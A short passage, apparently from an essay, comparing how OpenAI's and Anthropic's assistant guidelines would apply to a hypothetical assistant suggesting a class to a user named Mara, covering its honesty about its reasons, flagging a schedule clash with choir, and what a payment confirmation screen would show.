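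OpenAI's rules would allow the assistant to make the suggestion as a question. Their most useful instruction here is to raise overlooked consequences, which would have the assistant add that the class meets at the same time as choir. Anthropic's rules would have the assistant give its real reason for the suggestion, as far as it knew it. If Mara had a dot, the payment screen would show her the studio, the course, the total and the card. It wouldn't show the conflict with choir, although a dot with access to her calendar would have the information to include it.
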